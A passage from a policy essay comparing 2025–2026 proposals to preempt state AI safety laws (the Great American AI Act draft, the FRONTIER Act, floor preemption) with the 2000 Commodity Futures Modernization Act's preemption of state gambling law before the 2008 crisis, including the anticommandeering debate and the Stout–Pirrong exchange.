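The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Under the theory set out in the order, a state deceives consumers by proxy if it makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers. The Electronic Privacy Information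 Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory is sound, it would hardly affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require developers to publish plans and report incidents but do not dictate what a model tells its users.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard." It recommended that states stop regulating AI development but keep general laws, such as fraud and child protection laws. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." These were recommendations, so the framework's effect on state safety laws would have depended on how Congress wrote the standard.

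### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that paired preemption with binding federal duties. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), one of their reasons was the need for greater uniformity.

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The ban would not cover laws of general application, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, or laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

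The federal duties closely resemble SB 53's. The draft uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, and it too would require published frameworks, reports on new models and notice of incidents within 15 days. In several ways it goes further:

- California's law counts the theft of a model or a loss of control as an incident only if somebody is hurt, while the draft has no such condition.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, against $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.
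- Twice a year, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A developer that refused an audit or withheld records would face penalties, but one that rejected the auditor's advice would only have to report what action, "if any," it had taken in response. States would lose the power to write the rules but keep a share of the enforcement. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue for the federal penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

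The draft would also leave some conduct without a binding rule. Because it sets no later start date for the bar on state laws, California would lose its power to enforce its own framework requirement on the day of enactment, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors under the federal law. The bar and the federal duties would both expire after three years, so the federal framework requirement would apply for only two of those years.

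Other losses would last for the full three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a list from Trahan's office of the state laws affected. The list includes a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft's transparency and audit sections don't require developers to publish such summaries, so on that subject the draft would be deregulatory preemption, even though it offers a federal replacement for the state safety laws. A 15-day reporting deadline would also replace New York's 72-hour one.

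Trahan's office wrote that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized." The wording of section 121 makes this less certain. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, which counts as deployment under the draft's definition. California could argue that the exception for activities "upon or after the deployment" preserves that duty and the duty to report incidents involving a released model. The developer could respond that the release report mostly concerns tests done during development. Congress could resolve this by naming the state duties it means to displace.

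Critics of the draft focused on preemption. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much.

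### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that work, and incident reporting. It drops the earlier bar on all state laws about AI development. The preemption section has no expiry date. It exempts general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on state government purchases. Colorado's replacement law would probably survive because its notices and documentation concern individual decisions rather than catastrophes.

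The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal act would take over, and targets the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The word "new" is ambiguous, since it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, including SB 53's, or only obligations that a state creates after Congress acts. The summary supports the broader reading, but a court might give more weight to the statute's ordinary meaning.

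States would keep their powers outside those three areas. The clause does not mention whistleblower protections, so California could probably keep those in SB 53. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, is also not obviously a rule on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, though a developer could still argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

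The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. This would be stricter than SB 53, which lets developers decide what their frameworks require. The bill sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in spending would count as large and would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

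The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. No state safety law now in force grants a comparable power.

The timing problem remains, because large developers would again have a year to publish their frameworks. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

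### Federal oversight already in place

If Congress barred state safety laws today without imposing federal duties, developers would still face some federal oversight. Days before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an order establishing what Roll Call describes as voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, describes a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

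On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. The Lawfare article argues that this is in practice a licensing system, because a developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its products will hesitate to release a model the government has not cleared.

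This oversight is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, since it can keep a model off the market. But it does not require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or protect employees who raise concerns. The Information also reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was declining to say how the testing works. Oversight of derivatives was similar before 2008, when federal supervisors examined the largest banks that dealt in swaps but the public could see very little of the market.

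The FRONTIER Act would limit these improvised powers. Its emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court, and the Secretary would have to report every order to Congress.

### After the November 2026 elections

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it.

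Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith expect state laws to keep varying but think a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Trahan has already moved closer to the states' position. Broadband Breakfast reports that her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted.

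A floor would be easy to apply to some rules. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were again 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be more protective and survive. Comparing a federal audit with a state duty to publish test results would be harder, and somebody would have to decide which protects people better. A floor would also give up most of the uniformity that was a reason for the June draft. The technology industry still wants a single national rulebook, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out the case for one.

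The President can veto any bill Congress passes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Meanwhile, New York's safety law and Colorado's replacement act are due to take effect on January 1.

### Whether Congress can bar state laws without regulating

A moratorium with no federal rules might also be unconstitutional. The dispute centres on *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about sports betting. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorising such betting, but the provision at issue did not make the betting itself a federal offence. The Court struck down the provision because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, a principle known as the anticommandeering doctrine. The Court explained that valid preemption works through a federal law that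 "imposes restrictions or confers rights on private actors."

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think preemption requires a federal scheme for private actors. On their reading, the House moratorium would probably have failed as preemption because it removed state rules on AI developers without adding federal ones.

Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, disagrees, although he thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea. He first argues that wording alone cannot make a clause invalid. The moratorium's wording looks like a forbidden order to the states, but the airline deregulation statute is phrased the same way, and the Court in *Murphy* treated that statute as conferring a right on airlines.

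Riggs then argues that a right doesn't need a regulatory scheme to support it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, without any federal rules on how to make them. Courts also strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Supreme Court did this with an Illinois law that required a particular kind of mudflap on trucks. Riggs reasons that if the Constitution can displace state law without putting a federal rule in its place, Congress can too.

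Riggs also argues from the example of a valid statute that both regulates drug labels and preempts state labelling laws. If Congress repealed the federal labelling duties but kept the preemption clause, he finds it implausible that the clause would become an order to the states, since its wording would not have changed.

It is also hard to say what federal right Americans would gain from a moratorium that blocks only new laws. If California had banned students from using AI to write essays before the moratorium and Montana tried to do so afterwards, students would be free to use AI in Montana but not in California. Riggs answers that Americans would have a right not to be subject to AI laws passed after a certain date. The House text avoided this problem because it barred the enforcement of both old and new laws.

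His approach would not turn every order to a state into a private right, so *Murphy* would still apply to some federal laws. The sports-betting statute stopped states from lifting their own bans, which gave gamblers no new freedom that could be described as a right. A bar on state AI rules, by contrast, would free developers from those rules.

Riggs's reading fits the Court's words better, because they treat conferring rights as an alternative to imposing restrictions. The Carnegie reading still has some support, since the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints and wrote that preemption rests on a law that "regulates the conduct of private actors." Riggs can point out that the Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal scheme, but that only shows that the question is open.

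The choice of reading matters for the CFMA's clause. Under Riggs's reading, the clause is plainly valid, and more clearly so than the AI moratorium, because it gave swap traders a definite right to hold and enforce their contracts regardless of state gambling law.

Under the Carnegie reading, whether the clause is valid depends on what counts as the federal scheme. The Commodity Exchange Act as a whole regulates private traders in great detail, and a court could treat the exclusion of swaps as part of that scheme. But if the scheme must cover the same conduct as the displaced state law, the clause would probably fail, because it applied to swaps precisely when the futures statute did not. Federal power to pursue fraud in some swaps would be a weak substitute for such a scheme. If this strict version of the Carnegie reading is correct, Congress could not lawfully repeat for AI what it did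 for derivatives in 2000, but if Riggs is right, the Constitution leaves that choice to Congress.

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act should satisfy either reading on state safety laws, because both would place federal duties on developers. The draft is less likely to satisfy the strict reading on training-data summaries, because it would remove a state duty without replacing it with a binding federal one.

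### The proposals compared

The table sets the CFMA beside the AI proposals.

| Measure | Breadth | Duration | What states keep | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFMA (2000), enacted | Gaming and bucket-shop laws, for swaps and other contracts outside federal futures law | Permanent | Insurance law, general antifraud law, ordinary contract law | None for most swaps; SEC could pursue fraud in security-based swaps |
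| Budget-bill moratorium (2025), House version, struck by the Senate | Nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | 10 years | General laws that treat AI like other technology; laws with criminal penalties | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025), in force | Removes no law; directs lawsuits and withholds some broadband money | Until a president revokes it | All laws, unless a court strikes them down | None |
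| White House framework (March 2026), recommendations | State regulation of AI development and other laws judged too burdensome | For Congress to decide | General laws, including those on fraud and child protection | A "minimally burdensome" standard, with no new regulator |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026), discussion draft | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | 3 years | General laws, common-law remedies, laws on deployment and use | Frameworks, incident reports and audits for 3 years, with frameworks and audits starting up to a year late; none for training-data summaries |
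| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), introduced | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No expiry date | General laws, rules for users of AI, protection of minors, state purchasing | Minimum standards for frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders, with frameworks due after up to a year |
| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption (November 2026), outlined by Trahan | State laws less protective than the federal act | Not yet settled | More protective state laws | The federal act as a minimum |

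## The case that the derivatives precedent is a warning

Opponents of preempting state AI laws can cite derivatives as a warning. In 2000 Congress removed a state-law check on derivatives without replacing it, and a financial crisis followed eight years later. The historical argument comes mainly from the law professor Lynn Stout and from Brooksley Born, the former CFTC chair. The argument about AI comes from people who objected to the 2025 moratorium, mostly without derivatives in mind.

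### Stout's thesis

*Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout 2011) argues that the CFMA did more to cause the crisis than loose mortgage lending, careless credit ratings or financial innovation. It starts with the common-law rule on difference contracts, which let hedgers but not speculators enforce their contracts in court. Insurance law still works this way, so a homeowner can insure her own house against fire but not a stranger's.

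Speculators therefore needed another way to make losers pay, and organised exchanges provided one. Traders had to deal through a member who guaranteed the contract. Because members would bear the cost of a default, they demanded deposits and monitored one another. Stout credits this arrangement with keeping speculation from endangering the wider economy. By her account, futures exchanges were not involved in the banking crises of the nineteenth century and played no discernible part in the crash of 1929. Off-exchange futures were already unenforceable, and the Commodity Exchange Act then made them illegal.

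Stout illustrates the danger of speculation with Betty and Bob, who own no General Electric bonds and so lose nothing if the company weakens. Bob expects trouble and Betty doesn't, so he buys a credit default swap on the bonds from her. Each now bears a risk that did not exist before, and together they cannot profit, because one's gain is the other's loss. A hedge, by contrast, moves an existing risk to somebody better able to bear it.

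The total amount bet can also far exceed the value of the underlying asset. If four sellers each write a swap on the same $100,000 bond, a default can cost them $400,000 in total. Stout uses this to explain how trouble in the $1.3 trillion market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) became a general crisis. The buyers gain whatever the sellers lose, so the wider harm comes when a large seller cannot pay and other firms do not know which firms were relying on it for payment.

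Britain abolished its version of the rule in 1986. In a shorter essay, *Why re-regulating derivatives can prevent another disaster*, Stout writes that American regulators followed because they feared Wall Street would lose business. She calls the CFMA "a novel legislative experiment" that removed a centuries-old constraint "in one fell swoop." That description fits credit default swaps better than interest-rate swaps, because the 1993 exemption had already freed most interest-rate swaps from the rule.

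The market grew very quickly after 2000. Stout puts its notional amount at about $88 trillion at the end of 1999 and more than $670 trillion in 2008. She concedes that notional value is a "notoriously imperfect" measure, but gross market value also rose more than sixfold, from $3.2 trillion in 2000 to $20.3 trillion in 2008. However, she cites a 1994 estimate of $12.1 trillion in notional value, so the market had already grown about sevenfold by the end of 1999, before the CFMA. The 1993 exemption, which Stout treats as an earlier stage of the same deregulation, may explain some of that earlier growth, but the totals alone do not show how much the 2000 law added.

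Her best evidence of speculation is that the credit default swap market reached $67 trillion in 2008, when all the corporate and asset-backed bonds outstanding in the United States were worth $15 trillion. In the shorter essay, she calls it a "mathematical certainty" that most of this trading was speculative.

That goes too far. Suppose a bank buys protection on a $10 million bond from a dealer, who passes the risk to a second dealer, who passes it to a third. The three swaps have a combined notional amount of $30 million but serve a single hedge. The $67 trillion was also a worldwide figure, while the $15 trillion covered only American bonds. In the longer article, Stout considers such chains and reasonably, though not conclusively, finds it implausible that they explain so wide a gap.

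Stout also claims that she and others foresaw the crisis. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that off-exchange derivatives might set off a chain of failures among financial firms. Stout published her own warnings between 1995 and 1999, and the last predicted that cheaper speculation would increase systemic risk. There were also early losses, including Procter & Gamble's loss of $157 million on interest-rate derivatives in 1994 and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. The warnings were right about the kind of failure, though not about where it would start. Stout writes that it may have been "mere chance" that the losses came from mortgages.

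Her boldest claim is that the CFMA was "both necessary and sufficient to explain the crisis." She argues that it was necessary because mortgage losses alone were too small to do so much damage, and sufficient because unrestrained speculation can cause a crisis without any bad mortgages, as LTCM's almost did. She answers the objection that nobody has proved this by saying that nobody can prove any hypothesis, and that hers fits the evidence and has not been refuted. Several rival explanations of the crisis could pass the same test.

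### Born's account

After serving on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis, Born (2011) wrote in *Foreword* that deregulation was a major cause. She quoted the commission's finding that the 2000 law was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis."

She emphasises that Congress had fair warning. In September 1998 LTCM was close to defaulting on derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion, which it had acquired with less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's counterparties. A few weeks later, Congress still barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

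Ten years later, the insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. It had not hedged them or set aside capital for them, because it believed it would never have to pay. When AIG could not post the collateral it owed, the government rescued it and eventually committed more than $180 billion. Born adds that the swaps had helped to inflate the housing bubble by reassuring investors in mortgage securities. The millions of contracts between large firms worsened the panic because outsiders could not see who owed what.

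Born's explanation is much broader than Stout's, and derivatives are only one part of it. The Federal Reserve had the power to set mortgage lending standards nationwide but declined to use it effectively. The SEC supervised the five largest investment banks under a voluntary programme with too few staff to place examiners on site. AIG also had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose former director compared its task to that of "a gnat on an elephant."

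Born mentions the preemption of state gaming and bucket-shop laws only in passing, but another of her examples is closer to the AI debate. Federal law had barred state regulators from reviewing what issuers told investors about mortgage securities. The SEC was responsible for reviewing those disclosures but did little or no review, so almost nobody checked them. This suggests that replacing state oversight with federal oversight can leave a gap if the agency in charge does not use its powers.

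### The objection to preempting AI laws with nothing in return

Critics of the 2025 moratorium objected that it would remove state rules when Congress had made almost none of its own. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, called states "the only effective policy levers we have" against the concentration of power in AI companies. They value states for their speed and closeness to the people affected. They are not persuaded by complaints about a patchwork of rules, arguing that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs manage with local regulation and that AI companies already comply with stricter rules in Europe.

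Cars are an awkward example because federal law sets their safety standards and, in the airbag case, preempted a claim that state law required more. The European comparison is stronger because it involves the same AI companies.

Alvarez objects that the moratorium "offered no federal protections in return" and would have lasted far too long for a fast-moving technology. Large language models did not exist ten years before she wrote. She also blames the industry for much of the patchwork, because technology companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules.

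In her view, real conflicts between state laws are useful because they push Congress to act. In the 1990s, for example, courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable for their users' posts, and this helped bring about Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from much of that liability. Legal uncertainty also pushed Congress to act on swaps, but Congress responded by removing rules, which complicates her point.

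Many public officials shared the objection. Sanders and Schneier report that 17 Republican governors wrote a letter against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, told Congress in May 2025 that the bill proposed no regulatory scheme to replace the state laws. Their institutional interest in the laws they enforce does not make them wrong about what the bill contained. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. She said Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

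Few of these critics oppose all preemption. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum" but accepted that preemption could spare small companies high compliance costs. Alvarez would accept narrow preemption paired with strong federal protections. LawAI, a legal research group, called the moratorium "completely unprecedented" because it would have preempted a very broad category of state law and replaced it with nothing. The CFMA is a precedent for replacing state law with nothing, though it preempted far fewer laws.

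Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, is also wary of federal replacements. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that investors will not fund products that carry heavy liability, so AI companies should remain subject to ordinary liability and consumer law. She wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to enforce those laws, so that an industry does not escape the law entirely by capturing a federal regulator. Stout likewise wanted to bring back the old rule against difference contracts, which courts could apply without a new supervisor. But Teachout's example of what goes wrong is Section 230, and she does not mention swaps.

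### Two separate literatures

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the CFMA's preemption of state law and the proposals to preempt state AI laws, though several writers have compared AI with finance in other ways. The closest is Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), which argues that industry-run regulators could form part of AI oversight but never all of it. Gruver's *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026) likens today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. Common Dreams' *The Price of Deregulation* (2026) cites the 2008 financial crisis, but its argument is that a crash in AI investment would hurt ordinary workers.

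The warning therefore joins two literatures that developed separately. Stout and Born were writing about finance in 2011, and nothing in these works commits them to a view on AI. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. State gambling and bucket-shop laws were an imperfect check on over-the-counter derivatives. (Historical)
2. Congress removed that check without a federal replacement, which left nobody responsible for the market. (Historical)
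3. As a result, harm built up where the public and regulators could not see it. (Causal)
4. Congress repaired the gap only after a disaster. (Historical)
5. Preempting state AI safety laws without a federal replacement would repeat each of these steps. (Analogical)

The conclusion is that Congress should not preempt state AI safety laws unless binding federal rules take their place.

The fourth premise is the best supported, since nearly ten years passed between the CFMA and the Dodd-Frank Act. It also fits a wider pattern. According to Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, former CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz told a 2025 forum on AI that the main laws on financial markets had all followed crises, beginning with the Grain Futures Act after the First World War.

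The first two premises need qualifying. The first premise calls state law a check, which implies that it restrained somebody. The dealers' long campaign for legal certainty suggests that they took the threat seriously, though the market grew anyway. The second premise is true of the contracts but not of all the firms, because AIG and the big banks had federal supervisors. A more accurate premise is that no federal agency had the job of watching the market as a whole.

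The third premise is the most disputed, but the argument does not depend on Stout's version of it. If unregulated swaps only made a mortgage crisis considerably worse, as Born's account implies, leaving them unregulated was still a very expensive mistake.

The analogy in the fifth premise fits Born's account better than Stout's. Born complained that nobody could see the risks in the swaps market, and state AI safety laws largely aim to make risks visible through published safety plans and incident reports. If Congress blocked those laws and required nothing similar, the public would again depend on what companies chose to disclose. The check Stout described made speculation less profitable, because a winner could not count on collecting through a court. The closest equivalent for AI is a developer's liability for harm under general law, which the House moratorium would probably have left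 largely in place.

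## The case that the precedent does not count against preemption

Defenders of preemption can accept that a crisis followed the CFMA but deny that the loss of state law contributed much to it. For this argument to work, they must show either that the displaced laws did little good or that keeping them would have done more harm than good. The same test applies to state AI laws. Like the argument that the precedent is a warning, this one combines separate debates. Stout's critics were writing about swaps, and supporters of uniform AI rules mostly cite airlines and the internet as precedents.

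### Legal certainty for swaps

A ten-year swap is little use to a company if a court might declare it void in year six. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets argued in its 1999 report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, that parties needed to know in advance that a contract was lawful and enforceable, and warned that continued doubt would discourage innovation and drive business abroad. Because the market was so large, even a small chance that a court would void a whole class of contracts was a serious concern.

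Legal uncertainty also discouraged safeguards. The CFTC's 1993 exemption did not cover swaps that went through a clearing house, so dealers who used one to stop a firm's failure from spreading risked losing their legal protection. The group asked Congress to remove that risk and to put any clearing house for swaps under a regulator.

The group, the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, and CFTC chairman William Rainer's *Testimony Before the Senate Agriculture Committee* (2000) all traced the doubt to the federal futures statute. State gambling law became more important once Congress decided to remove swaps from that statute. A losing party could no longer argue that its swap was an illegal future, but without preemption it could still have argued that the swap was a wager, and courts in different states might have disagreed.

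This is a good argument for making swaps enforceable, but not for leaving them unsupervised. Congress could have made them enforceable and also provided for supervision, which is broadly what it did in 2010. The group wrote that the market might need regulation later. Interest-rate and currency contracts also made up 98% of the notional value of the market it was describing, so its case for certainty was much better tested for those contracts than for credit default swaps.

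### The replies to Stout

Gambling law is also poorly suited to managing financial risk. A court can enforce a swap or refuse to, but it cannot make the seller hold capital, and if the court refuses, the buyer loses its protection just when it needs it. Three critics raised versions of this objection to *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (Stout 2009), which proposed bringing back the rule on difference contracts. Courts would then enforce a privately traded derivative only if at least one party owned the underlying asset or was legally bound to acquire it.

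Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, argued that the old rule would have made no difference to AIG. According to Pirrong, most of the firms that bought AIG's swaps were large banks hedging mortgage securities they held, so a court applying the rule would have enforced the contracts. He argued that without AIG, the banks would have borne the losses and the government would have rescued them directly. He conceded that AIG's willingness to sell protection had led banks to hold somewhat more of these securities.

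If Pirrong is right about the buyers, AIG would have failed even with state gambling law fully in force. Stout replied that AIG and Goldman Sachs had traded swaps on bonds that neither of them owned. Pirrong and Stout contradict each other on the facts, and neither offered evidence in the exchange.

Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute objected that hedgers need speculators, and that speculators need to trade with one another. In his example, an airline buys protection against higher fuel prices from a hedge fund. The fund later wants to pass on the risk, and another fund is most likely to take it. Neither fund uses fuel, so the contract between them would be unenforceable. Knowing this, the first fund might charge the airline more or refuse to sell it protection.

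Stout answered that speculators could trade on private exchanges, which would impose their own margin and capital rules. Pirrong doubted that exchanges restrain speculation, because some of the largest speculative failures, including Barings Bank's in 1995, took place mainly on exchanges. He also pointed out that people had once objected to clearing at the Chicago Board of Trade because the rule on wagers might make cleared trades unenforceable. If so, that rule discouraged one of the best protections against a chain of defaults.

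Pirrong and Stout also disagreed about whether a court could tell a hedge from a bet. Pirrong doubted it, citing British Petroleum, which sells oil and so has risks to hedge, but also speculates in oil derivatives. Stout thought the objection groundless because insurers have long checked whether a customer has something to lose, and her rule would put that burden on the parties. Her answer works well for a credit default swap, which names a particular borrower or security, but less well for an oil company whose exposure changes daily.

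Pirrong also found an error in Stout's best-known statistic. She had put the credit default swap market at $67 trillion, apparently by adding $25 trillion of swaps on single borrowers to a $41.9 trillion total that already included them. The corrected figure is still nearly three times the $15 trillion of American bonds with which she compared the market. Wallison cited industry data showing how much these totals overstate the exposure. For the 1,000 borrowers with the most heavily traded swaps, gross positions of $15.3 trillion came to $1.4 trillion after netting. Stout did not address either point in her reply.

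The third critic, Jean Helwege of Penn State, blamed excessive borrowing for the crisis and recommended down payments for home buyers and more capital for investment banks. Stout agreed that capital and margin requirements can restrain speculators, but asked why only governments should impose them. The critics made a strong case that gambling law was a poor way to supervise the swaps market. Their case supports replacing state law with something better at least as much as it supports removing state law without a replacement.

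### Airlines and the internet

Other federal laws that removed state rules without replacing them have a much better reputation than the CFMA. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer offer several of these laws as models for AI in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

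The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of fares and routes and stopped states from imposing their own. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) lists state laws that the Act did not affect, including those on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. Federal safety regulation of aircraft also continued.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access, along with "multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce." A state could still apply its sales tax to online purchases on the same terms as other purchases. Congress originally set the ban to last three years, then made it permanent in 2016.

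Inflation-adjusted air fares fell over the decades after 1978, and online commerce grew enormously after 1998, but neither trend shows how much preemption contributed. Airlines could cut fares because the federal government had stopped controlling them, and preemption only kept states from interfering. Online shopping would surely have grown even if a few more states had taxed internet access. The airline preemption clause also blocked New York's attempt to protect passengers stuck in grounded aircraft.

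Bullock accepts that deregulatory preemption can be wise. He argues that both statutes displaced narrow, well-understood categories of state law, after Congress had decided that neither the states nor the federal government should regulate those subjects. By 1978 both had regulated air travel for decades. A ban on all state laws regulating aeroplanes would have been out of the question, yet the 2025 moratorium was roughly that kind of ban for AI.

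By this standard the CFMA is a mixed case. It displaced only gambling and bucket-shop laws, which lawyers had understood for generations, but it applied to contracts that were changing fast. So even a narrow clause can go wrong if Congress does not understand the activity it is exempting from state law. AI development today is more like the swaps market of 2000 than the airline industry of 1978.

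### Conflicting rules and dominant states

Frazier and Thierer's main argument for preempting state AI laws is that firms operating nationwide would face a patchwork of rules. They count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied that many such bills only create task forces or provide funding. It cited a tracker that in July 2025 listed 56 bills that would impose general duties on private companies. Six of those bills had passed. The law firm Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) uses a broader count and reports that states enacted 150 AI-related bills that year.

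The patchwork of state AI safety laws is so far small. Frazier and Thierer warned that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill would bring "bespoke reporting requirements" and regular outside audits. But New York then amended its bill to follow California's law, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two laws' text as nearly identical. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

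Thierer (2025) told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He objects that one or two large states will set policy for everybody. A company that offers the same model nationwide will tend to follow the strictest state's law, so voters elsewhere live under rules they had no part in making, and their own states cannot test a lighter approach.

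This argument is strongest for rules that change the product, such as a ban on releasing certain models. It is weaker for a duty to publish a safety plan, which places little burden on people in other states and gives them the same information as Californians. It is also hard to combine with the patchwork argument. If every company follows California's rules, there is one national rule in practice, though most of the country could not vote for the legislators who wrote it. A patchwork of rules and national rules set by individual states arise together only if different states are strictest on different subjects.

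Thierer would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee frontier models, with more authority and money if necessary. He argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge these models. His proposal goes further than the CFMA, which gave no agency the job of overseeing the swaps market. He and Frazier also argue that a moratorium would not leave AI unregulated, because general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply.

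Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, argues for uniformity with unusual authority because he signed the first broad state AI law. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes him warning in 2024 that a patchwork of state rules could "deter competition in an open market." A year later he backed the federal moratorium. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) reports that he wanted to suspend state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote "a true 50-state solution." The House moratorium did not guarantee that Congress would write one.

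### What compliance costs

Fixed costs hurt small firms most, because a startup may need nearly as much legal advice as a company a hundred times its size. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites Harvard Kennedy School research in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If nothing else changes, that 20-point fall means the startup was already spending a tenth of its revenue on fixed compliance costs. Not every small firm that uses AI bears such a heavy burden.

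Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The figures in circulation are estimates, mostly for other kinds of law:

- Fortune repeats an estimate that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The number appears to come from a study of the EU's proposed AI Act. CEPS (2021), the think tank that worked on the study, objected that critics were using its upper bound without a clear explanation.
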